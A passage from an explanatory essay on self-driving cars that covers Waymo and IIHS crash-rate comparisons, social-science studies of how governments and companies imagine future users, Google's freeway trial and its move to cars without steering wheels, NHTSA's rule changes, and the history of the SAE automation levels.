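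A biased benchmark would be a bigger worry than chance. Waymo raises the human figure for crashes with any injury because it assumes that police never hear about 32 per cent of them. Without that correction, the reduction would still be about 74 per cent. Waymo does not correct the other two outcomes in this way. Its cars also sometimes travel empty, which leaves fewer people to injure. But empty cars still deploy their airbags, and airbag crashes fell by about as much as injuries.

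Insurance data suggest that the newer age of Waymo's vehicles does not by itself explain their lower claim rates. The reinsurer Swiss Re and Waymo compared third-party claims over about 25 million miles. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that property-damage claims were 88 per cent lower for Waymo than for all human-driven cars and 86 per cent lower than for the newest ones. Bodily-injury claims were 92 and 90 per cent lower, respectively.

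The results apply to city streets in places with little snow. Waymo leaves motorways out of the comparison. The human average includes drunk and exhausted drivers, so the figures do not show how Waymo compares with a sober, attentive driver. Streetsblog USA (2026), which campaigns for safer streets, called the bar set by human drivers "way too low".

Deaths are too rare for a separate comparison. More than 36,000 people died on American roads in 2019, and Americans now drive about 3.2 trillion miles a year. At that rate, 271 million miles of driving would result in only about three deaths, so chance could easily hide a real difference.

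### An outside check

IIHS has also made its own comparison in *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), using Waymo's mileage but its own reading of the crash reports. The researchers began with 1,692 records that companies had filed with NHTSA between July 2021 and December 2024. Many were duplicates or trivial, such as a car scraping its underside on the way into a car park. The researchers read each account and kept only the crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 of these in about 50 million miles, or roughly 1.3 per million. The human rate in the same areas was about 4 per million, so Waymo's was 68 per cent lower. The same Poisson calculation gives an interval of about 60 to 76 per cent for that reduction.

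This comparison also relies on coders' judgement, but only about whether a crash was serious enough to count, not about what caused it. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) gives reductions of 76 per cent in Phoenix, 71 per cent in Los Angeles and only 35 per cent in San Francisco, with a 4 per cent increase in Austin, where the sample was small. Waymo's own figure for injury crashes in San Francisco is a 90 per cent reduction. The two San Francisco figures cover different outcomes and use different benchmarks. IIHS used the crash rate of the whole urban area, while Waymo gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most, and dense districts usually have more crashes.

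The effect of removing the driver is clearer when crashes are separated by type. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars hit other vehicles from behind 91 per cent less often than human drivers did, but were hit from behind only 40 per cent less often. A driverless car can avoid its own errors and some of other people's, but human drivers can still run into it from behind.

The overall reductions, 68 per cent in the IIHS comparison and 82 per cent for injury crashes in Waymo's, are well above the one-third that IIHS estimated in 2020. The most likely reason is that Waymo's cars not only detect hazards well and don't get tired, but are also designed to keep to the speed limit, the kind of choice that Mueller had asked for. The figures are therefore little evidence of how safe a car would be if its owner could choose a more aggressive style of driving, or of how safe other companies' cars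 are. IIHS counted 50 police-reportable crashes involving cars from Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi firm, but could not calculate a rate because only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) avoids the need for mileage by comparing the mix of crash types across all driverless firms, but this method cannot show whether any of them crashes less often.

### More cars as the cure

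These results do not address Braun and Randell's second claim, about automobility. They argue that once experts and carmakers have defined the problem as the driver, a car without a driver looks like the solution, and society ends up with more cars and more roads. Carmakers benefit both by selling the solution and by being held responsible only for defective vehicles, while everyone treats all other vehicles as safe. Replacing car journeys with safer kinds of transport comes to seem unnecessary. Braun and Randell put the worldwide toll at about 3,500 deaths a day and conclude that automobility is "irremediably violent".

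The word "irremediably" goes too far. The authors accept that road-safety work has helped to reduce deaths, at least in Western countries, and an 80 per cent fall in injury crashes would be a considerable improvement even if some people still died. Their argument works better as a warning about where attention and money go. They show convincingly that promoters present self-driving cars as the answer to road deaths, but they don't measure whether this has led any government to spend less on buses, railways or safer streets. Waymo replies that society need not choose between self-driving cars and other safety measures, because private money pays for its cars, and that lower speed limits and better roads would make its own passengers safer too.

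More driving could also cancel some of the safety gain. Waymo argues that total mileage would have to rise by more than 80 per cent before its cars caused a net increase in crashes, which it considers unrealistic. The arithmetic is wrong, and in one respect the error weakens Waymo's own case. If injury crashes per mile are 82 per cent lower, a Waymo car would have as many in about 5.6 miles as a human driver has in one. A robotaxi that replaces a private car could therefore make long empty trips between passengers and still reduce the total number of crashes.

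If the passenger would otherwise have taken a train or stayed at home, the robotaxi trip replaces no human driving, and even a very safe car adds some risk to the street. The net effect depends on which journeys robotaxis replace, and crash reports do not record how the passengers would otherwise have travelled.

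## How companies and governments picture the future user

Companies and governments make assumptions about what people want from travel years before anyone can ride in self-driving cars, and social scientists have looked for those assumptions in strategies, laws and publicity. In *Responsibility, rationality, and acceptance*, Graf and Sonnberger (2020) sorted passages of text by theme (qualitative content analysis) to reconstruct how organisations with a stake in autonomous driving imagine its future users. They found three themes: responsibility for driving, rationality in making decisions, and acceptance of new technology.

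### A responsible, rational and willing person

Each theme goes with a certain kind of person, who also appears in other documents. Where the theme is responsibility, this is often the error-prone driver of the 94 per cent figure, who should leave the driving to a machine. Yet most of the experts in Audi's *The “SocAIty” study 2021* (2021) thought it likely that anyone who owns an autonomous vehicle, or sits in it as its driver, would still bear a high degree of responsibility and be liable for their own errors. The two views are compatible if the error is something like neglecting brake maintenance, but they conflict if the car needs a fallback-ready user. Its maker then relies in an emergency on a person whose driving it considers inferior.

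The imagined rational user compares time, money and risk, and switches to a self-driving car when it offers more. In 2019 the Finnish Transport and Communications Agency wrote that the customer "most likely wants" a vehicle that manages much of the journey, so that the people inside can do something else. *Governance cultures and sociotechnical imaginaries of self-driving vehicle technology* (Mladenović, Stead and colleagues, 2020) quotes this as typical of how officials imagine the public, as people who ask for a better service but not for social justice. The agency's guess is plausible for commuters, but less so for people who like driving.

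If rational people would welcome self-driving cars, then anyone who hesitates seems to lack information, and gaining acceptance means informing them. Finnish officials advised public bodies to "show the public that they are actively involved in the development" to build trust and speed up adoption. They also suggested joint campaigns with industry.

Puhe, Fleischer and Schippl (2025), in *Technology assessment in the mobility sector*, cite Graf and Sonnberger, among others, for the finding that attempts to involve the public have treated people as potential users rather than as citizens with visions of their own. Customers can buy or refuse, but people who never ride in a robotaxi may still live on a street with many of them. As citizens, they can ask for fewer cars, a better bus service or a lower speed limit.

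A carmaker has good reason to think about customers, since it will fail without them, and a roads agency may write "customer" out of habit. The criticism is stronger when a government pictures future users as customers, because governments also decide what the public gets a say in.

### Finland, Britain and Germany

Mladenović and colleagues compared 28 government documents from 2013 to 2019, eleven each from Finland and the United Kingdom and six from Germany. They looked for explicit goals and for assumptions hidden in the wording and pictures.

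All three governments expected self-driving vehicles to make traffic safer and more efficient, but their central assumption was that the vehicles would help the national economy grow. Finnish officials described growth almost as a condition of survival for a country with few raw materials and long distances. The British government wanted to become "a world leader in shaping the future of mobility", and the German ministry recalled that Germans had invented the motor car. Older people came into the argument largely through the dependency ratio, the number of people outside working age compared with those in it. This framing treats them as an economic problem for the technology to ease and does not address where they would like to go.

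The governments differed more in what they expected of the person in the car. Finnish officials expected that person to supply data. They assumed the traffic system would have the origin and destination of every automated vehicle, and noted in brackets that the security and privacy issues "have to be solved". British officials worried about hackers and wanted users to be able to delete "sensitive" data, a term they did not define. In Germany, a national ethics commission based its guidelines on personal autonomy and people's right to decide what happens to information about them. Mladenović and colleagues think even the German guidelines give citizens a passive role, because the state protects their autonomy for them and responds to their distrust with information and digital education.

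Finnish law also had no definition of a driver. It referred to a road user, who had to be identifiable but could operate the vehicle remotely. Lawmakers can thus change who counts as a driver without anyone in the car doing anything differently.

According to the study, officials in all three countries wrote "customer", "consumer" or "user" more often than "citizen". Mladenović and colleagues support this with quotations rather than a count, and several come from a single Finnish report on the costs and operations of road authorities, which one would expect to mention customers. The finding that governments tied the cars to economic growth is better supported, because that link appears in many kinds of documents in all three countries.

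### Who is missing from the picture

Promoters also show the future on test tracks and in advertisements. In *Stabilizing/Destabilizing the Driverless City*, Forlano (2019) draws on sources including a carmaker's advertisement and a visit to Mcity, the University of Michigan's test site for automated vehicles. She argues that companies and officials perform the "already-here-ness" of driverless cars, mixing fact and fiction until the future they want seems inevitable.

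Forlano's clearest example is Uber's Pittsburgh trial, announced in August 2016. Passengers could order a self-driving car, but each one came with an engineer who could take the wheel and a co-pilot who took notes. To Forlano, their presence showed that the cars were not yet safe on their own. Waymo has since introduced driverless taxis, so the example is no longer evidence against the technology in general. It is still useful to count the people a company needs to run its demonstration and compare them with the people in its advertisements.

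In addition to their criticism, Forlano's team made short films about streets, parking, deliveries and commuting, and built a device with 100 tokens that two people use to invent stories about a future city. They wanted to show that several futures are possible, including some without driverless cars. Such exercises widen the range of ideas but cannot show which ones most people would choose.

The pictures also suggest that the driver was assumed to be a man. In the electricity companies' advertisement of the 1950s, the father sits in the driver's seat even though nobody needs to drive. *Keeping Autonomous Driving Alive* (Both, 2020), an ethnography of visions and masculinity in the field, discusses people who value being chauffeured over driving, but also the celebration of control and technical mastery. In these visions, a man can evidently give up the wheel and still be in command of the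 machine.

People who cannot drive, such as blind people, gain little from plans for Level 2 or Level 3 cars, which still need someone able to drive. Only a car that never needs to hand control to the person inside would let them travel alone. A company that advertises independence for disabled people while selling driver assistance is therefore promising something its product cannot deliver.

### Three ways to stop for a pedestrian

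Even when a self-driving car does exactly what the driver used to do, the position of the people around it may change. Deirdre Mulligan and Helen Nissenbaum developed the handoff model to trace such changes. In *The Concept of Handoff as a Model for Ethical Analysis and Design*, they reject the idea that one part of a system can replace another that performs the same function without changing the system's ethics and politics. To apply the model, one chooses a function and identifies who or what performs it before and after the change, how each does so, and what else has to change to make the new arrangement work.

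In *Through the Handoff Lens*, Goldenfein, Mulligan and Nissenbaum (2019) apply the handoff model to three archetypes: driver assistance, fully driverless cars, and connected cars, which exchange data with other vehicles and road infrastructure. They argue that the interface between person and car largely determines what happens to the user's privacy, autonomy and responsibility.

All three archetypes share the function of braking for a pedestrian. In an ordinary car at 50 km/h, the driver sees someone step off the kerb, presses the brake pedal and perhaps makes eye contact with the person. Nobody records where the driver was looking, and the driver is held responsible for braking too late.

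With driver assistance, the software may brake first, but the driver must watch the road and brake if it does not. Drivers therefore have to decide how long to wait for the software, a decision they never faced before, and at 50 km/h the car travels about 14 metres in each second of waiting. The carmaker may use a cabin camera and warnings to make sure drivers pay attention, so they give up some privacy. They can still intervene, but they are not free to read or look away, and they will often remain responsible for a collision even though they share control of the brakes with the software.

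When a fully driverless car brakes for a pedestrian, the passenger plays no part and may not notice the pedestrian. The interface asks only for a destination and perhaps offers a button to stop the ride. The operator knows where the passenger went, and the car's outside cameras film the pedestrian, who never agreed to it. The passenger is free from driving but cannot choose to slow down early and wave someone across. Responsibility should move to the company along with control, but whether it does depends on the law.

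A connected car might brake for a pedestrian whom neither its driver nor its own sensors can see. For example, a camera on a lamp post could detect a child behind a parked van and warn the car, which would slow down before the child appears. This is an advantage over the other two designs. Whether driver or passenger, the person inside must keep the car connected and its software up to date, and let it share its position. If the network can slow the car, the person also has less control over its speed. If the warning comes too late, the camera's owner, the network operator, the carmaker or the driver may be at fault, and an injured child's family may struggle to find out which.

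Cars within the same archetype can also differ in who can override whom. *Designing Accountable Systems* (2021) distinguishes cars in which the human can take over at any time, cars in which the machine can override whatever the human does, and cars that the human cannot influence at all. The first two kinds could both have a brake pedal, but in the second the software can override the driver's braking, so it would be unfair to hold that driver to the same standard as one whose braking cannot be overridden.

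The three archetypes overlap in practice, since a driverless taxi is usually connected to its operator. The model lists losses that a comparison of crash rates leaves out, but it has no scale for weighing them against the gains. A pedestrian, for example, may well accept being filmed by a car that is much less likely to hit them. The model also works for things other than cars. In *Algorithmic Transparency and Participation through the Handoff Lens*, Abdu, Chambers and colleagues (2024) used it to study how the US Census Bureau adopted differential privacy, a mathematical technique that protects individuals by adding noise to published statistics. They could examine a change that the bureau had made, whereas the car archetypes were partly promises.

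### What people do in the car

Stayton, Cefkin and Zhang (2017), in *Autonomous Individuals in Autonomous Vehicles*, tested one such promise with 14 people at Nissan's research centre in Silicon Valley. Nissan planned to have remote staff help its automated cars out of difficult situations. The simulator was a real car without an engine, surrounded by screens. On two short drives to an imaginary meeting, participants met roadworks and the scene of an accident, where the car stopped. To get past, it would have to cross a double yellow line and drive on the wrong side of the road. A remote supervisor could view the scene through the car's sensors and send the car a new path. The participants, who had work to do on their laptops or phones, could also take over at any time.

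No users intervened until the car was approaching an obstacle. Some stopped the car and switched the automation back on, others lost patience after it had been standing for a while, and others left everything to the system. Those who did nothing did not necessarily trust the system, since watching closely was another way to deal with distrust. At the roadworks, a 25-year-old analyst touched the wheel to take control just as the supervisor's instructions reached the car.

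Politeness also affected the handover. One intern could see how to get round the obstacle and did not want to "bother" the supervisor, who might have harder cases to deal with. Another participant hesitated to take over because it felt like "taking away their job". He also wondered whether he was allowed to, since "somebody else is in charge of my car", although the researchers had told everyone that they were free to drive. He found it relaxing that someone else was in charge. A designer who assumes that people will take over whenever it saves time would not have predicted that some would hold back out of politeness.

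The participants' willingness to use the automation depended on the journey. Several said they would sooner trust the car with their own safety than with that of friends, colleagues or relatives, and one said he would switch the automation off if his partner were in the car. Stayton and colleagues conclude that being responsible means being in command, not only being statistically safe. But if the automated car is much safer, the man would put his partner at greater risk by taking over. The researchers accept that accident figures and experience might change people's minds.

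Privacy concerns depended more on who was watching than on what data was collected. One designer said he would feel as if someone were "stalking" him if a human supervisor knew his location, but that a virtual agent would bother him less even if it collected the same information. Another participant objected to using a computer voice to hide the human supervisor, saying people have a right to "know what is real".

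Most of the participants worked for Nissan or its partner Renault, some of them on automated or connected vehicles, and the simulator posed no risk of injury. The study therefore cannot show how common these reactions would be among ordinary motorists, though it does show that even people who build such cars were unsure of their own role.

Drivers of cars already on the road describe less orderly handovers. In the interviews for *Navigating Algorithmic Opacity* (2026), one driver recalled that the system had simply turned off in heavy traffic on a six-lane highway. Others had accidentally switched it off by barely touching the brake pedal. Designers treat control as either on or off, but a driver who rests a foot on the brake may only want to be ready. The interviews rely on memory, so a driver who remembers no warning may have missed one, though a missed warning would leave the driver about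 as unprepared as no warning at all.

### What people say they want

Puhe and colleagues began with people's lives instead of the car. They have used their method in 90 interviews across several studies. It starts with a conversation about the relatives, friends, shops and clubs a person visits. The person then keeps a travel diary for seven days. In a second interview, the researchers introduce robotaxis, minibuses and private automated cars, and ask how these would fit into journeys from the diary.

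A mother who worked three days a week said she would probably work longer if she could use the commute for herself and to prepare for the day. A retired man would let a car drive him on his twelve-hour trips to France so he could look at the scenery, but preferred to drive himself in town. An older woman who did her shopping on foot wanted a small shared bus on a circular route, and more benches to wait on. The mother and the retired man resemble the customers in the policy documents, at least for some of their journeys. The woman on foot did not want a car, so a survey limited to which automated car she would buy would have missed her idea.

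Van Wynsberghe and Guimarães Pereira (2022) reached a similar conclusion in *The politics and imaginary of ‘autonomous vehicles’*, using interviews and workshops from a project on connected and automated vehicles. They found that the technology solves a different problem from the mobility problem described in policy documents. When participants defined that problem in their own terms, they also imagined other futures.

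Puhe and colleagues point out that people who attend such workshops tend to be highly educated and to share similar ways of life, so they seldom represent the wider public. In a German survey cited in the paper, about two-thirds of people wanted citizens to have more say over controversial technologies. This demand was above average among older people and people with little schooling or low incomes, who are under-represented when participation takes place. The workshops are good evidence that official plans omit some wishes, but they do not reliably show how many people have those wishes.

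### From a vision to a design

A strategy paper is evidence of what officials promised. To show that the promise influenced a design, a researcher must identify a decision that someone would have made differently without it. Most studies of imaginaries do not identify one.

Mladenović and colleagues note that Finland's new Road Traffic Act replaced continuous yellow road lines with white ones, which machine vision can detect more easily. The change was made partly for cars that hardly anyone owned, but human drivers have to get used to it as well. White is the usual colour in most of Europe, so Finnish lawmakers may have had other reasons, and the wording of the act alone cannot show how much machine vision influenced them.

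All three governments hoped for economic growth, yet they treated the passenger's data differently, so the hope of growth cannot by itself explain their rules. Mladenović and colleagues look to each country's culture of government for an explanation. Differences between the countries' industries might explain as much, and three cases are too few to tell which explanation is better.

Stayton and colleagues worked inside Nissan, the company whose vision they were testing. Many participants felt better when they learned that the remote supervisor only plotted a path and did not steer the car with a joystick. But Nissan had already chosen this arrangement, so the experiment shows how people reacted to it, not why the company adopted it. The researchers recommended that supervisors seem more like air-traffic controllers than call-centre staff, but they do not report that Nissan acted on this.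 Interviews with developers and dated design records would be better evidence of how companies choose their designs, particularly where a company changed its plans after watching people use its cars.

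## Google's freeway trial and the car without a steering wheel

Google's self-driving car project, now Waymo, originally planned to sell a system that drove on freeways while a human supervised. After watching its own staff use the system in a trial, the company dropped this plan and set out to build a car that would never ask anyone to take over.

### The commuters

Waymo's *Why we’re aiming for fully self-driving vehicles* (2015) is the company's own account of the trial. In autumn 2012 the engineers thought the software was good enough for people outside the team to try, so they found Google employees who volunteered to use the project's Lexus cars on the freeway part of their commute. The volunteers drove to the freeway and merged by themselves, then settled into one lane and switched on the system. Google told them that the technology was at an early stage and that they must pay attention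 all the time, ready to take over at any moment. This is the supervising driver's role at Level 2. The volunteers signed forms promising to supervise the car in this way, and they knew they were on camera.

Google called the system AutoPilot, a name also used for Tesla's better-known product. According to Business Insider's *Google's self-driving car project stopped working on a system* (2019), Google warned the volunteers that it would take the system away if the cameras showed them breaking the rules.

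The volunteers in Google's freeway trial liked the self-driving cars. One woman found she now had the energy to exercise and cook for her family after work, and a man who loved driving his sports car was glad to escape the tedium of commuting. But some of them stopped watching the road. One turned round to search the back seat for his laptop, so he could charge his phone from it, while the car was travelling at 65 mph (105 km/h), or 29 metres per second.

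In October 2017 Waymo showed journalists videos from the trial for the first time. *Google ditched autopilot driving feature after test user napped behind wheel* (Dave, 2017) reports that volunteers napped, put on make-up and fiddled with their phones at up to 56 mph (90 km/h). "What we found was pretty scary," said John Krafcik, Waymo's chief executive. The blog post does not mention the napping, which was the most alarming case.

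According to the blog post, the trial began in autumn 2012, but Waymo told Dave that the filmed tests took place in 2013. Both can be right if the trial ran through the winter. The accounts also differ on what led to the decision. In 2017 Krafcik, who had joined only in 2015, said the company decided a couple of days after the nap. According to the blog post, the decision came from the tests in general and from a wish to help people who cannot drive. By the time Krafcik told the story again, at the Frankfurt motor show in 2019, Tesla and Cadillac were selling systems of the kind Google had abandoned, so Waymo had a commercial reason to tell it.

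### From a nap to a driverless car

The company called its difficulty "The Handoff Problem". Its argument, put together from the blog post and Krafcik's remarks, goes like this:

1. People trust automation very quickly once they see that it works.
2. The better it works, the more they trust it and the less they watch the road.
3. To take over safely, a driver must be paying attention and must also know what is going on around the car.
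4. Improving the automation therefore makes any remaining handover more dangerous, until the car no longer needs one.
5. The company should skip the stage in between and build a car that makes the whole journey without human help.

Bainbridge's answer to the same difficulty was to train operators more. Google's was to have no operator.

Government Technology's *Self Driving Cars in California Handed Control to Human Drivers* quotes Google's figures showing that its cars needed a test driver to take control immediately once in 785 miles at the end of 2014 and once in 5,318 miles a year later. At a steady 65 mph, 5,318 miles takes 82 hours. Someone who spent an hour of each working day on the freeway would wait about four months between handovers, and would then have to act at once. This is only an illustration, because the figures come from test drives rather than commutes, but it shows why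 a nearly sevenfold improvement in the software does not make the supervisor's job easier.

### Five, eight and seventeen seconds

The blog post supports the third step with two findings. A Virginia Tech Transportation Institute study found that drivers needed five to eight seconds to regain control safely. In another study, which NHTSA published in August 2015, some participants took "up to 17 seconds". At 65 mph, a car travels about 494 metres in 17 seconds, which is more than a quarter of a mile, as the company said.

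The second study is by Blanco, Atwood and colleagues (2015), in *Human Factors Evaluation of Level 2 and Level 3 Automated Driving Concepts*. Google knew it well, since it was one of the two companies that supplied test vehicles and one of its employees was an author. In the experiment with the 17-second result, 25 people rode round a test track in a Lexus that simulated Level 3 at up to 45 mph (72 km/h). They could watch films or play games on a tablet. Each of them received three takeover requests:

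| Takeover request | Average time to take the wheel | Shortest and longest | Distance at 65 mph in the average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staged, beginning with a message to prepare | 17.0 s | 6.2 and 24.0 s | 494 m |
| Urgent, with no visible hazard | 2.3 s | 1.1 and 5.0 s | 67 m |
| Urgent, with a box on the road ahead | 2.1 s | 0.7 and 3.6 s | 60 m |

People took 17 seconds on average to respond to the staged request, and 24 at most. For the first 20 seconds, the request only told them to prepare for manual control and displayed a countdown. They had seen a training video, so they knew that more urgent warnings would follow. Fourteen took over during the countdown and the other eleven within the next ten seconds. Blanco and colleagues suggest that people were following the instructions rather than ignoring them. Like the drivers in the Iowa simulator who had a minute to reach their exit,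 they took longer because they had the time. The automation would have kept steering for the whole 494 metres.

When the display told the same people to turn the system off "now", they all responded within five seconds. This is a better measure of how fast people can respond, though it slightly overstates their speed because an alarm sounded and the car was already braking. It also records only when they took hold of the wheel, not whether they understood the traffic around them by then, a question the blog post was right to raise. Nobody hit the empty cardboard box, which was about ten seconds away when the warning came. One participant pressed the pedal too lightly to switch the automation off, and the car stopped by itself.

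The post gives no title for the study behind the "five to eight seconds". The closest results in the work of Blanco and colleagues, mostly at the same institute, come from an experiment with a Level 2 car. Drivers took an average of 4.8 seconds to regain control when the only alert was a light, and 6.3 seconds when that light was yellow. When the seat also vibrated, they took 1.3 seconds. If Google meant these figures, they mostly measure how long busy people take to notice a small light.

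### Could the drivers have been kept awake?

Another experiment in the same report supports Google's case better than the number Google chose. In it, 56 people supervised a Level 2 car while they sent emails and looked things up on a tablet at the experimenters' request. The experimenters then made the car drift out of its lane. With an alert, 53 of 54 drivers took over without being told to, but without one, 23 of 49 did not take the wheel until the experimenter told them to. A Level 2 system may fail without detecting the failure, and the supervising driver is there to take over when that happens.

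The experiment also tested prompts, which the car gave some drivers whenever they had not looked at the road or instruments for two seconds. Each prompt began with a light, then added a vibrating seat and finally a sound if the driver did not respond. These drivers spent about 35 per cent of the time before a prompt looking at the road or instruments, compared with 18 per cent at random moments for drivers who got no prompts. Prompting roughly doubled attention, but drivers still looked away for about two-thirds of the time, which is too much for someone supervising the car. The experimenters had set the distracting tasks, so people might pay more attention if left to themselves.

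The accounts of Google's trial mention a signed promise, filming and a threat to withdraw the system, but no warning when a driver looked away. The trial is therefore good evidence that promises and cameras do not keep everyone attentive, but it does not show that other measures would also fail. The accounts also omit the number of volunteers, the distance they drove and how many of them misbehaved. Without a comparison group, it is hard to say how much of the behaviour the automation caused, since commuters also use their phones and nod off in ordinary cars. But these volunteers knew that their employer was filming them, and customers would probably have behaved worse.

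Mary Cummings, a Duke University professor who studies how people work with automated driving systems, shares Google's pessimism. She told Business Insider that relying on a human to intervene in anything safety-critical is "a red herring", because people will never do it reliably enough.

Google's test drivers had taken control quite often, though. Fortune (2016) reports that they did so for safety reasons 69 times in the period covered by the company's report to California. Google replayed these events in a simulator and found that the car would otherwise have made contact with another object in 13 of them, ten through the software's fault. Unlike the commuters, who were only trying to get to work, these drivers had the job of watching the road. The count also includes only the occasions when a driver did step in. Even so, it shows that handover can prevent crashes and that the software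 of the time still needed it.

### A car with nothing to hold

In May 2014 Google unveiled a small prototype without a steering wheel or pedals, so the passenger could not take over, either when asked or on impulse. Fortune (2015) describes it as gumdrop-shaped and reports that Google hoped to bring the technology to market by 2020.

Google regarded the lack of controls as a safety feature. It told the regulators that if occupants had controls, or even information about what the car was doing, they might try to override the system's decisions and make the journey more dangerous. People had already been error-prone drivers and poor supervisors, and the company now expected them to cause trouble as passengers too. This claim went further than anything the freeway trial had tested, since the problem there was that commuters did too little.

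The prototypes that drove on public streets did have controls. California required a test driver who could take over immediately, so Google fitted a removable steering wheel and pedals. According to The Next Web's *Google had nearly 50 self-driving cars on the road in October* (2015), 25 prototypes and 23 Lexus cars were on the streets that month, and all could be driven manually. California's requirement was reasonable, given the 13 collisions that test drivers had prevented according to simulations.

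In December 2015 California published draft rules for self-driving cars for public use. The Christian Science Monitor's *Google's self-driving cars still need humans, says company report* explains that people could lease a self-driving car but not buy a fully autonomous one, and that they would need special training as well as an ordinary licence. The draft thus made Google's passengers reserve drivers again, although the company had designed its car around the belief that they could not do that job. Since 2018, however, California has allowed companies to apply for permits to test cars with nobody at the wheel.

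By then Waymo was using Chrysler minivans, which have ordinary controls. Passengers had just two buttons of their own, one to start the ride and one to ask the car to pull over when it next could. Waymo could therefore free the passenger from driving without removing the steering wheel, and it avoided most of the legal problems it had had with the prototype.

### Whoever or whatever is driving

That trouble came from the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, which set out what equipment a new car must have. American carmakers certify that their own cars meet the standards, and NHTSA tests for compliance. The regulations define the driver as whoever sits "immediately behind the steering control system". In November 2015 Google asked what this meant for a car with no such seat. It suggested that NHTSA could treat the word "driver" as meaningless, apply it to the computer, or take the driver's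 position to be the left front seat, whether or not anyone sitting there could drive.

NHTSA (2016) replied in February that the driver of Google's car was the self-driving system. The agency reasoned that if no occupant can drive, the driver is "whatever (as opposed to whoever) is doing the driving". It also agreed that no federal standard expressly requires a steering wheel.

This helped Google less than it seemed to. The brake standard requires a foot control, and the lighting standard requires a switch that the driver can work by hand or foot. The computer has no hands or feet, and NHTSA held that it could not override the plain wording through interpretation. Other standards require controls to be "operable by" the driver and warning lights to be "visible to" the driver. Google could argue that its computer met these, but the agency had no test to confirm it. NHTSA would have to change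 the rules for such cases, or Google could apply for an exemption by showing that its design was equally safe.

Consumer Watchdog, an American campaign group, dismissed the letter as "semantics", since it did not allow anyone to test a car without a steering wheel. The letter was slightly more useful than that, because it identified which standards stood in the way. But it covered only equipment and the particular car Google had described. It treated the computer as the driver for purposes such as a brake test, and did not settle who pays when the car hits someone.

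### The proposals of 2026

In 2022, NHTSA adapted several crash-protection standards to vehicles that might have no driver's seat or steering wheel. In March 2026, it proposed changes to the rules for equipment that a human needs to drive. One proposal, in the Federal Register (2026), would no longer require a gear display in vehicles without manual controls. Another would exempt them from the standards for clearing and wiping the windscreen, because NHTSA reasons that these standards exist to let a driver see out.

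On 26 June, NHTSA proposed changing the brake standard, which it had identified to Google as an obstacle ten years earlier. In *US regulator proposes ending manual brake rules for driverless vehicles*, Vimal (2026) explains that vehicles built only for automated driving would no longer need a hand- or foot-operated brake control, while cars that keep manual controls would stay under the existing rules. The agency's latest proposal, on 23 October, would change the lighting standard. In *NHTSA Proposes Cyan Lights For AVs, And Other Conveniently Tesla-Specific Changes*, Carter (2026) reports that the changes include specifications for cyan lights on automated vehicles.

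The steering wheel is at an earlier stage. In July Jonathan Morrison, the head of NHTSA, said that the agency would "absolutely" consider ending the requirement for one in driverless cars, according to Claims Journal's *US to Explore Allowing Driverless Cars Without Steering Wheels* (2026). He was stating an intention in an interview, not making a formal proposal. According to the 2016 letter, no standard expressly requires a wheel, so the task is to rewrite the standards that assume there is one. The law firm Sidley lists four more such standards that NHTSA added to its agenda in 2026, including those on rear visibility and electronic stability control. At the end of October the brake, gear-display, windscreen and lighting changes were still proposals.

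In the same week as Morrison's interview, the European Union began to require a camera that watches the driver's face. A country could sensibly adopt both this rule and the American plan, because the camera is for cars that people drive and the plan is for cars that nobody can drive. Popa (2026), in *US may scrap the steering-wheel rule for driverless cars*, instead presents the two policies as opposite answers to one question.

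The purpose-built vehicles that stand to gain most from the American changes are Tesla's Cybercab and the robotaxi made by Amazon-owned Zoox. Neither has a steering wheel, although Carter describes Tesla as the only company with such a car. Zoox says more than half a million people have already ridden in its vehicles. Funk (2026) reports in *Some robotaxis approved to operate without steering wheels* that regulators cleared Zoox in July to deploy up to 2,500 of them over two years. Amazon hopes eventually to build as many as 10,000 a year, so the permitted number is about three months' output at full production. To deploy more than that, Zoox will need another exemption or new rules.

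None of these equipment rules measures how well the computer drives. If a car has a wheel and pedals, someone might still correct the computer's mistakes, as Google's test drivers did, but a car without them depends on its software and whatever help staff can give remotely. NHTSA plans to develop objective, repeatable tests of automated driving, but the Office of Management and Budget lists this work as a request for public comment on how to assess it. The agency has therefore made more progress on removing the human's controls than on deciding how to test the software that replaces the human driver.

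## The SAE levels of driving automation

In its 2016 letter to Google, NHTSA decided who was driving one car. For cars in general, engineers, regulators and journalists mostly use the six SAE levels, defined in the standard J3016. SAE International lists clarifying the human driver's role as the standard's first purpose. But according to *SAE J3016 as a Learning Device for the Driving Automation Community* (2024), an anniversary report, the standard began as a set of technical terms and only later expanded to recognise what humans do.

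### Three scales in two years

Two public bodies published scales in 2013. The German Federal Highway Research Institute (BASt), which was studying the legal consequences of automation, sorted driving into five categories. In the highest, "full automation", the car still had limits but could detect them and bring itself to a safe stop. In the United States, NHTSA defined five levels, numbered 0 to 4, according to how far the human still carried out the safety-critical functions.

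SAE's committee reviewed the German scale, discussed it with BASt and, by its own account, largely adopted it. The committee's main addition was Level 5, for a system that can drive wherever a human reasonably could. It changed the names to fit the new level, so BASt's "full automation" became "high automation", or Level 4. NHTSA's top level had included both cars with a limited operating domain and cars without one.

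The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith, in *SAE Levels of Driving Automation*, announced the result as a 12-page report from a committee on which he served. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to On-Road Motor Vehicle Automated Driving* (2014) named all six levels but defined only the top three in detail. Three revisions followed:

- **September 2016.** The text grew to 30 pages, with detailed definitions for every level. It also changed the human's role at Level 4. In 2014, a Level 4 system could ask the human to take over, but had to keep driving if nobody responded. From 2016, it had to cope without expecting any help.
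- **June 2018.** SAE International added terms and corrected a few errors. By then the text also included a statement that the levels are not a ranking.
- **April 2021.** SAE revised the standard jointly with the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), through a working group from nine countries. The 41-page text distinguishes Level 3 more clearly from Level 4 and defines remote driving and remote assistance.

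Barbara Wendling, who chaired the SAE committee, used the example of a driverless car stuck behind a double-parked vehicle to explain the remote roles to SAE International's magazine. If someone in an operations centre steers the car past with a joystick, that person is driving and the car is at Level 3. If they send instructions and the car carries out the manoeuvre itself, it is at Level 4.

SAE International and ISO began revising J3016 in August 2023, and a United Nations working group has "SAE J3016-2026" on its agenda for 7 to 11 December 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules. The agenda does not show whether SAE has published that edition or what it changes. Standards sellers list the 2021 edition as current.

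### Who does what at Levels 2, 3 and 4

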